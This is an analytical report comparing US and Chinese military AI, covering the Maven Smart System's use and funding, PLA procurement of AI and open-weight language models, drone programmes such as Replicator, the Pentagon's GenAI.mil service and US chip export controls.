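The totals also don't show how much of the work Maven did. CSIS writes only that the United States used it "to help strike" the first thousand targets, and planners may have chosen many of those before the war. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

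Stanley, the official in charge of the system, called it "magic on the battlefield", but his admissions are more informative. He said the Pentagon was really good at using the software tactically but not at connecting it to supply chains, and that it had yet to work out how to sustain such a pace for 90 or 180 days.

### Users, money and two programs of record

The war with Iran sped up Maven's spread. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. At the conference that Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had over 100,000 by September. All of the Pentagon's combatant commands, its joint regional and specialised headquarters, were using it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands,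 according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, thinks demand is strong simply because people like using it.

The cost is harder to establish, because Maven's budget is classified. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the limit by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System*. DefenseScoop (2026) found in the budget papers that the Pentagon has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion for the 2027 financial year to widen access to the platform, which is more than the contract's limit through 2029.

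In August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir services through the following March. This sum often appears alongside the others, but Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reported that Feinberg did not specify the products. Feinberg also praised Palantir's work on delays in munitions production, so the money should not be counted as spending on Maven without better evidence.

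Accounts of Maven also give two dates, 2023 and 2026, for when it became a program of record, a status that brings its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The dates refer to different programmes. Project Maven began in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and in 2022 the Biden administration divided it. The NGA received the work on imagery, including the vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office received the Maven Smart System's licences and text functions. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that Congress delayed the transfer. The NGA's share, called NGA Maven, became a program of record on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*.

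On 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, a status it had not gained in 2023. He also moved its management from the NGA to the AI office and its contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco said the change was useful mainly as a signal to the armed services to start organising training and maintenance. She also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little formal structure, and worried that the new status might stifle it.

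It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In August the system had a new director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, but an official said the department was still evaluating its "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). That autumn the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said in late November that Solsbury no longer held the post. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge. The article still described the program of record as something the leadership had ordered, and the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed that the change was complete.

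### Recognising Chinese ships

The recognition models have been used least on the targets that would matter most in a war over Taiwan. The Maven team began working on recognising Chinese vessels in 2023 and has since gathered a huge amount of data from satellites, ships, ports, buoys and infrared cameras. One defence official told Manson that the United States watches the PLA "all the time" to get training data. Some of the best data had been discarded. While planning an algorithm for hunting submarines, the team discovered that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The navy resisted sharing the data before it agreed.

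In the summer of 2025 the team showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that its software could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that the software recognises destroyers only some of the time, and she told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the boats that would carry the software have a single camera, and one drop of ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. More lenses would help, but the boats would have to be designed to include them.

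Attempts to put Maven's models on drones have also gone badly, for reasons that have little to do with China. Suppliers delivered algorithms late, each type of drone needed its own integration work, offices fought over control, and some manufacturers preferred their own software. A model that works well on satellite pictures with a large computer may also do poorly on a small computer processing video from a rocking boat.

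Some American planners think they could accept this. They told Manson that commanders at sea might give merchant ships time to leave an area, then declare it hostile and attack whatever the software found there. The software would then only need to detect vessels, which is far easier than identifying them. The argument has some merit, because open water contains fewer confusing objects than a city. But it assumes that neutral ships would leave and that American vessels could reliably avoid the area. The approach would also use up many missiles, because the PLA could fill the area with cheap decoys.

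### What Iran can and cannot show about China

The Iran campaign is good evidence that American staffs can use the Maven Smart System on a large scale in a real war. They used it to run a thousand strikes in one day and kept using it for weeks. The platform would bring the same benefits to the early hours of a war with China, and to strikes on ports and airfields, which don't move. Losing a satellite link matters less when an officer already has a runway's coordinates.

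Staff need a constant supply of fresh images to target moving ships. The Maven team started training models on satellite images in 2020, partly because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones. That made sense against most opponents, but China has anti-satellite weapons. Iran can jam signals but has not shown that it can destroy satellites.

The platform's many feeds offer some protection, because if one satellite stops working, the map still shows what radar, aircraft and intercepted signals have picked up. But many of those feeds reach the map over the same communications links. If the PLA jams the links, a headquarters could lose many sources at once, and the symbols on its map would become outdated, possibly without looking any different. The PLA could instead use dummy ships or imitated radar signals to supply false information, which the software would combine into a convincing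 picture.

The Pentagon has begun to plan for some of this. Mazol told the September conference that secure computing power was one of its biggest challenges, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants government-owned centres in the most important regions, and computers in containers close to the fighting. The request for money was still before Congress in September. Local computers would let a unit in the Philippines or Japan keep working after it lost contact with the United States. But the unit would have only the data its own sensors collected and what it had received before the link failed, and it could not send new pictures of Chinese ships back to the engineers who retrain the models.

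## What is China's military doing with AI?

China's military is trying to buy AI for almost everything it does, from hunting submarines to writing up medical records. The PLA advertises publicly for suppliers, so outsiders know a lot about what it wants, but much less about whether the products work or whether ordinary units use them. American forces have a clear lead in decision support, which they have used on a large scale in war, but the evidence does not show that they lead in every use of AI.

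### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

The PLA describes its modernization as a sequence of three stages. A mechanized force has modern tanks, ships and aircraft. An informatized force connects them with networks, so that a patrol plane can pass a ship's position to a missile battery on the coast. In intelligentized warfare, AI sorts the information on those networks, recommends actions to commanders and steers unmanned weapons. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA is working on networks and AI at the same time, so it is adding AI to networks it has not finished building.

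PLA theorists think of a modern armed force as a system that stops working when its connections fail. An American air attack on a Chinese landing fleet would depend on tankers, radar aircraft, satellite links and command posts, and a fighter squadron that lost all of these could do little. The PLA uses the term "system destruction warfare" for attacking such connections first, to paralyse an opponent without having to destroy every ship and aircraft. It plans to use AI to help find the weak points and strike them, an approach it calls "multi-domain precision warfare". The Maven Smart System's shared links make it an obvious target.

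In its annual report on China's military, released on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China expects the next revolution in warfare to come when armed forces fully absorb AI, big data and advanced computing, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. The Pentagon also concluded that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, which produces text and images, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). DefenseScoop also reported that the Pentagon saw China investing during 2024 in military AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, help with decisions, cyber operations and "information campaigns".

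Investment does not prove that a system works, and the Pentagon asks Congress for money to meet the threats it describes. But its analysts can draw on classified intelligence, so their judgments deserve some weight even where they publish no evidence.

On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's senior leaders, that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and develop its information networks to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) gives no deadline for that system, although Xi repeated that the PLA must meet its 2027 goals. He also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions, closer supervision of major projects and a continued fight against corruption.

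Xinhua, China's state news agency, publishes what the Party wants people to know, so its account is good evidence of Xi's priorities but almost no evidence of progress. The demand for tougher testing might mean that Xi doubts what his officers tell him about new equipment, but leaders of every military make such demands.

### What the PLA asks suppliers for

The most detailed public evidence is a collection of more than 9,000 PLA notices to suppliers, compiled by Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA published about a dozen such notices a day in 2023 and 2024. The researchers read a large subset closely, focusing on command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

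Many of the naval projects concern submarines, because American ones are harder to detect than Chinese ones. Submarine hunters listen with sonar, but the sea is noisy, and differences in temperature and salinity bend sound. The PLA asked for data on all of these, and for AI that could recognise a vessel by its sound against that background. It also wanted software to improve torpedo homing, and a worldwide model of underwater conditions based on satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature.

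The PLA wanted algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, orientation and probable equipment. China would need this information to jam or destroy American satellites, but satellite operators also need some of it for peaceful purposes, such as avoiding collisions. The researchers acknowledge that the Chinese word for "target" in these notices can mean any object that a sensor is observing. The PLA also asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications.

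The PLA sought software for commanders that would read news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Another project was a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles (320 kilometres) away, far enough to reach across the Taiwan Strait and over Taiwan itself.

Some of the requests have little to do with fighting the United States. The PLA wanted a library of material for making deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. One security project called for over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. The PLA also asked for tools that search phones for signs of gambling. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whose phones the PLA wanted to search, but they think it may be watching its own soldiers.

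All of this is evidence of what the PLA wanted to try. The researchers had no information on which projects succeeded, how well the products performed or whether units adopted them. Their collection contains no classified contracts or major weapons, so it could miss the PLA's best systems and its most expensive failures.

The figure of 9,000 is also easy to misread. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out the notices, and their definition of "AI-related" included data collection and hardware that might support AI. In several categories they included doubtful cases. Because many notices were vague or covered several tasks, they did not count them by task, so the study cannot show what share concerned American ships. They also set aside most notices about robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers, so the study offers little evidence on whether the PLA cares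 more about sensors than about drones.

Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA wanted many of these tools for use against American ships and submarines. That is reasonable, since the United States might come to Taiwan's aid, but the same software would also help China find Japanese and Taiwanese vessels. Because the PLA was the customer, the researchers also assume that some ocean research had a military purpose.

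The PLA wrote these notices for Chinese companies and had little reason to mislead them, so the notices are better evidence than a parade or a speech. But an officer who wants money for a project has good reason to describe it in language Xi favours. The researchers also have policy aims, and use their findings to argue for faster buying by the Pentagon and against relaxing controls on chip exports. The notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so anyone who wants to check the selection has to ask the researchers.

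### What Chinese military writers hope for

Articles by Chinese officers and military academics describe similar ambitions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with the PLA, as well as public statements by senior officers. The Chinese writers want to use AI in every part of the kill chain and combine information from land, sea, air and space. They also hope to make unmanned systems cooperate and to move data faster. The official military press often discusses logistics. The PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or overtake the American military by the middle of the century.

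Most of these hopes are about connecting systems. A model that finds a destroyer is of little use if the missile battery cannot receive the coordinates in time. American forces had the same problem before the Maven Smart System, and no public evidence shows how far the PLA has got in solving it.

Wang and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise how hard this will be, and that better-connected forces could have new weaknesses. If the PLA depends on one network to find and strike ships, American forces will have the kind of target that the PLA's own doctrine calls for attacking.

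Journal articles are a weaker guide to the future than budgets or orders. Chinese military academics, like American ones, build careers on new concepts, and they write under censorship. RAND does much of its research for the American military, which has an interest in both the PLA's ambitions and its weaknesses. RAND's review and the CSET study agree, which makes it fairly certain that the PLA wants AI throughout the kill chain. But both examine the PLA's intentions, so their agreement is not evidence that it has succeeded.

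### DeepSeek and Qwen on military networks

Chinese companies release many of their language models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run it on their own computers. The PLA can therefore use a commercial model on a closed network without the developer's permission or knowledge.

Two US House committees published a joint report in November 2026 that includes PLA purchasing records naming such models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them.

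| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use on a military office network |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Development work for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting and checking medical records, helping doctors with decisions |
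| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems |

The July notice for the cyber range is the most warlike, because the PLA wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". But a cyber range is for training, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The notices for office work and medical records describe software much like what hospitals and companies everywhere are buying. CSET's collection also contains requests for DeepSeek's models, so the House investigation is not the only evidence of the PLA's interest.

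The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, which could have been anything from a sale to a joint hacking project.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the investigation mainly concerned American companies' use of Chinese models, so the PLA was a side issue. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, on which they think Washington acted far too late. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and build an American alternative,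 and a link with the PLA helps their case.

That interest may have influenced which records the committees chose, but it does not make the records false. They are, however, weak evidence against the companies they name. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States, and that it has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has never paid one. The PLA can likewise use Qwen without any help from Alibaba. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes such help more likely, but a purchase notice does not prove that Alibaba provided it.

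The PLA still needs powerful computers to run these models. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a separate congressional commission found the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips because Chinese chips lag behind.

### Demonstrations and working equipment

China has shown the public a drone swarm called Atlas. In a true swarm, the drones share their positions and what they have seen, and software divides the work among them. The software assigns each drone an area to search, sends several after a target, and has others take over when one crashes. This lets one operator direct many aircraft. A drone light show is technically much simpler because each drone follows a preprogrammed path.

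A successful demonstration shows that the drones can fly together at a time and place the organisers chose. Viewers cannot tell how autonomous the drones were, how many earlier attempts failed, or what would happen if an enemy jammed the links between them. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA was still asking suppliers for better ways to pass data within mixed swarms, so it evidently did not consider that problem solved.

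China also has a reason to show its swarms at their best. Probasco and colleagues describe how Beijing uses military drills and propaganda to convince people in Taiwan that resistance would be futile. Footage of a swarm can serve that purpose whether or not the swarm would survive in combat.

The PLA certainly has drones in service. On 17 January 2026, a PLA WZ-7 surveillance drone spent four minutes in the airspace of Pratas, a Taiwan-controlled island in the South China Sea. It may have been the first confirmed PLA violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace in decades, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). But an ordinary autopilot can fly such a mission, so the flight is not evidence of AI. Many claims about Chinese military AI are based on the mistaken assumption that every drone is intelligent.

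The same bulletin reports that the PLA had used drones to test spoofing transponders, the devices that broadcast an aircraft's identity. A drone that broadcasts another aircraft's identity could mislead any software that relies on those signals, including American software, so the PLA could make an opponent's AI less reliable without using advanced AI itself.

The PLA may well use AI most widely for security at its own bases. Large Chinese cities already have cameras that recognise people by their faces and the way they walk, and the PLA's requests for base security were very similar to one another, which suggests that it was ordering products already on the market. Beijing also reportedly uses generative AI in disinformation campaigns aimed at Taiwan, though it is not clear how much of that work the PLA does. Neither use would help the PLA find targets for its missiles, such as aircraft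 carriers.

### Purged generals and wary officers

Like many militaries, the PLA wants decision-support software, but one of its reasons is unusual. Probasco and colleagues found that it wants the software partly to compensate for officers whose judgment it does not trust. But someone still has to notice when the software is wrong, and an officer who cannot assess a battle unaided will struggle to assess the software's recommendations. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, would make this worse.

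Xi has meanwhile removed most of his senior commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. The commission had by then lost five of the six members Xi appointed in 2022, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline specialist who has never commanded troops in the field.

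Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, because he hopes machines will make up for them. This is plausible but hard to prove. The Chinese government published its national AI plan in 2017, and the PLA issued the notices in CSET's collection before Zhang and Liu were purged. The PLA would probably want AI under any leadership, if only because the United States has it.

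The effect of the purges on how officers use AI is easier to predict, though there is no direct evidence of it yet. In a year of investigations, officers have a reason to defer to the software, because following it gives them an excuse if they fail and overruling it does not. Officers could keep formal control while fewer and fewer of them exercised it.

In public, the PLA insists on human command. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The number that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. *PLA Daily* writers argue that AI can sort data and draft options but cannot bear responsibility for war.

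The rise is smaller relative to the paper's coverage of AI, which grew from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same years. The reassurance appeared about 5 times for every 100 articles on AI in 2018 and about 6 times in 2025. Lim's keyword searches show that the PLA has kept authorising the same message as its interest in AI has grown, but they can't show what officers believe. After the war with Iran, the paper also urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

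Lim also searched for signs of concern about fabricated data. If units exaggerate their results in exercises, a model trained on those results will learn from false records. Xi's calls for honest testing and against corruption therefore bear directly on AI.

Party control creates a further problem. In the July session Xi insisted that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", according to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026). AI could help a leader who wants to monitor every unit from Beijing. But in a war, American forces would try to cut the communication links that central control depends on. If they succeeded, junior officers would have to make decisions themselves, with local software and little practice. The PLA could instead give its weapons more autonomy, but that would fit poorly with the Party's concern for obedience.

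Finally, the PLA has not fought a major war since its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. The Americans found many of Maven's faults only by using it in real conflicts. The PLA has to rely on exercises, other countries' wars and perhaps Russian help. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) cites a report in The Economist that PLA soldiers trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. The claim needs some caution because it comes from anonymous people familiar with European intelligence reports. If it is true, the PLA knows that it lacks combat experience. Training with veterans could teach its soldiers a good deal about drones, but it would not provide wartime pictures of American ships.

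### Comparing the two militaries use by use

US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI in their March 2026 annual threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That judgment is about China's abilities in general, not which military is better at a particular task. A comparison by task is possible but lopsided, because current and former American officials talk to journalists about their failures and their Chinese counterparts do not.

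Neither military has shown that it can reliably identify the other's ships in wartime. Maven's models recognise Chinese destroyers only some of the time, and the PLA has published no accuracy figures. The Americans have nearly a decade of experience in finding and correcting mistakes. The PLA would have an advantage near its own coast, where shore radars and land-based aircraft could supplement its satellite data.

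The United States has a clear lead in decision support. American staffs relied on the Maven Smart System for weeks in the war with Iran. The PLA has asked for many such tools, but there is no public evidence that it has used one on a comparable scale. It may have a secret system, but could not have tested it in a war of its own.

China's strength in drones is probably manufacturing. The House chairmen complain that DJI's products came into wide use on American farms, in police forces and on building sites before Washington restricted them, and an industry of that size could help to supply a war. But a swarm needs software as well as cheap airframes. Too little is known about Atlas to say whether Chinese swarm software is ahead of American software, and the Pentagon's attempts to put Maven's models on drones have gone badly.

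American companies still make the best language models, but their lead matters less for translation or summaries than for the hardest tasks. It has also narrowed in cyber operations. The House chairmen cite an unnamed American developer, which found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model performed comparably to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer has a commercial interest in warnings about a Chinese rival, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations.

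Access to models may matter as much as their quality. The Pentagon had to remove Claude from its systems after a contract dispute, whereas the PLA can keep running any open model it has downloaded. American forces could also run open models, but these are usually weaker. Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in the best models does not guarantee that its military will use AI better.

Neither country has shown much progress in using AI for military logistics, though Chinese military writers discuss it frequently. The Pentagon has yet to connect the Maven Smart System properly to its supply chains. Poor logistics would hurt the United States more in a war between them, because its supplies would have to cross the Pacific.

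## What else has the United States done in response?

Since 2018 the United States has tried both to build up its own military AI and to hold back China's. The Pentagon has created offices, drone programmes and software services, while the Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips. Officials cited China to justify most of these measures, but the first AI office spent much of its effort on problems that had little to do with China. Replicator, the programme most plainly designed for a war with China, delivered far fewer drones than promised. The chip controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, though their effect on the PLA is indirect and hard to measure.

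### The Joint AI Center and its successor

The idea of a central AI office is older than Project Maven. GovAI's *JAIC* traces it to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders, recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on 27 June 2018. Futurism reported that the Pentagon had about 600 AI projects at the time and estimated that the centre would cost $1.7 billion over six years.

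In its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense gave rivalry as a reason for speed, saying that heavy investment in military AI by other nations, "particularly China and Russia", threatened to erode American advantages. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) quoted Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA as saying that China was treating AI as the United States had treated going to the moon.

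The centre's first projects were much less warlike. Its director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had moved there from Maven. His Senate testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), repeated the warning about China and Russia almost word for word, then described the centre's work. One team was predicting when the Army's H-60 helicopters would need repairs, another was adapting Maven's tools to help with wildfires and hurricanes, and a third was looking for intruders on military networks. A larger project directed at "peer and near-peer competitors" was still in "the early problem-framing stage".

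Shanahan had chosen the helicopters partly because there was enough data to train a model and the savings would be easy to measure. That was a sensible way to learn, and more reliable helicopters are useful in any war. But the projects would have made just as much sense without a Chinese threat, which helped justify the centre more than it shaped its early work.

The centre also had little power. It coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, but the armed services kept the money and ran the projects. The centre hired researchers from RAND to examine the Pentagon's AI work, and they concluded in 2019 that the department had not given the centre the authority or resources to do its job.

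In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre with its data office and an in-house software team to form the Chief Digital and AI Office, which later took over the Maven Smart System. It did this largely for internal reasons, since AI models need data and a separate office had managed it. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that by November 2023 the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, but many were still in testing. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Bajak that the department was "struggling to adopt" advances from the previous machine-learning breakthrough.

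### The 2021 commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had investments in AI companies. He had also chaired the Defense Innovation Board when it proposed a central AI office. Robert Work, Maven's founder, was vice chairman. Much of the early advice to the Pentagon on AI therefore came from a small circle of people.

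In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. They also wanted to keep American chips at least two generations ahead of China's, partly by working with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

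The 2025 goal is hard to check because "AI-ready" has no agreed test. As a rough indication, the Maven Smart System had just over 20,000 users in May 2025, in a department with about three million military and civilian personnel. The export controls of the following year were a clearer follow-up to the commission's advice on chips.

### Replicator's target and its count

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary under President Biden, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. She said the PLA's great advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States would respond with large numbers of cheap autonomous craft that it was willing to lose. She wanted to speed up a "too-slow shift" towards equipment that was "small, smart, cheap, and many". The idea suited Indo-Pacific Command, which was working on a plan called "Hellscape" to fill the Taiwan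 Strait with drones.

Hicks promised "multiple thousands" of drones within 18 to 24 months, which meant by August 2025. The Pentagon found about $1 billion for the Replicator programme over two years. Press reports after the deadline put the number delivered in the hundreds. The Pentagon kept the exact count and some of the models secret, but if "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the programme delivered less than half the minimum Hicks promised.

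The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen drones were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different manufacturers at once. The PLA asked its suppliers for help with a similar problem in 2023 and 2024.

Replicator got some equipment to the forces faster than the Pentagon usually does, and its supporters can reasonably say that a normal programme would have produced nothing in two years. But Hicks had justified it by the need for large numbers, and it delivered only a few hundred drones.

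### From a drone group to a drone command

In 2025 the Pentagon passed Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within US Special Operations Command. The group has not published a count of deliveries comparable to Replicator's. Two more reorganisations followed in 2026. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems and defences against them. The new office took authority from the armed services, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

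On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. It would both buy and use drones, so that engineers could change a design as soon as troops found a fault. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon needs new legislation for the command and hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027. That is only three months before the end of 2027, when the Pentagon thinks China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan.

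Hegseth's main example in the announcement was Ukraine, which he said showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". China does not appear in Vincent's account. This difference from Hicks's speech matters because a war with China would call for different drones than the war in Ukraine. In December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Drones at that price typically have a range of a few kilometres to a few tens of kilometres. They would be valuable to infantry already on the ground, but could not reach Taiwan from any large American base.

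The Pentagon is also asking for much more money. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 financial year. For 2027 it has requested $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

| Part of the 2027 Drone Dominance request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
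| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, the item most clearly about machines working together, is about 8 per cent of the total. Other items probably include some AI, but headlines that call the whole sum AI spending are misleading. The two requests also cover different things, so the increase is not exactly fourfold. The Pentagon requested far less, a little over $1.5 billion, for the Maven Smart System in the same year.

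In October Hegseth also asked for about $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Oliverio describes this request as separate from the $53.6 billion, but notes that the budget papers do not make clear how the two are related or whether all of the extra money would buy drones. Adding the two amounts might therefore count the same money twice.

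Hegseth predicted that the department would have "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. The previous December, the Army had forecast tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Hegseth may have meant the 2027 fiscal year, which had begun two weeks before he spoke. Replicator's record is a good reason to wait for deliveries before relying on these forecasts.

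### GenAI.mil and an "AI-first" force

The Pentagon has had more success in deploying AI for office work. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models to summarise documents, draft reports and analyse data. The first model available was Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at the launch that there was "no prize for second place" in the global race for AI. More than a million people had used the service by February 2026.

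That is a very fast start for government software, and it contrasts sharply with Replicator. The website needed no factories, and the companies had already built the models. But the number of users is a poor measure of military value, since someone who asks a chatbot to shorten one email counts as much as someone who uses it every day to plan shipments. The race with China also explains little of the demand, because office workers everywhere were adopting the same tools.

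In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" fighting force. He ordered seven flagship projects, including work on drone swarms, AI agents to help run battles, and the expansion of GenAI.mil. He wanted new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and gave officials the power to waive rules that stood in the way. The strategy presents military AI as a race in which the United States must extend its lead over its adversaries.

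Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its makers and users intend. The case for speed rests partly on this assumption, which he stated as a principle without estimating either risk. It might hold for a tool that drafts reports but not for one that recommends targets.

The clearest result since then has been the spread of the Maven Smart System, partly because of the war with Iran. There is much less public evidence on the swarms and battle-management agents. Thirty days is also very little time to test a model for military use, especially one that its own developers are still learning about.

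### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration turned to denying China the chips used to train large AI models. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips working together, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for selling China advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later extended these rules.

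Commerce officials said they restricted chip sales because China was using advanced computing to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make its military planning, logistics and autonomous systems faster and more accurate. They also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. Because of military-civil fusion, the government did not think it could rely on Chinese civilian buyers to keep the chips from the PLA, so it applied the restrictions to the whole country.

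The first rules limited both a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data link on its best chip and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 the government closed that gap by relying mainly on a measure called total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The main limit in the 2023 rules was 4,800.

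President Trump loosened the controls after a summit with Xi in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January, the same week that Hegseth presented his "AI-first" strategy. Officials had previously refused licences for chips like the H200 by default. Under the new policy, they would judge applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

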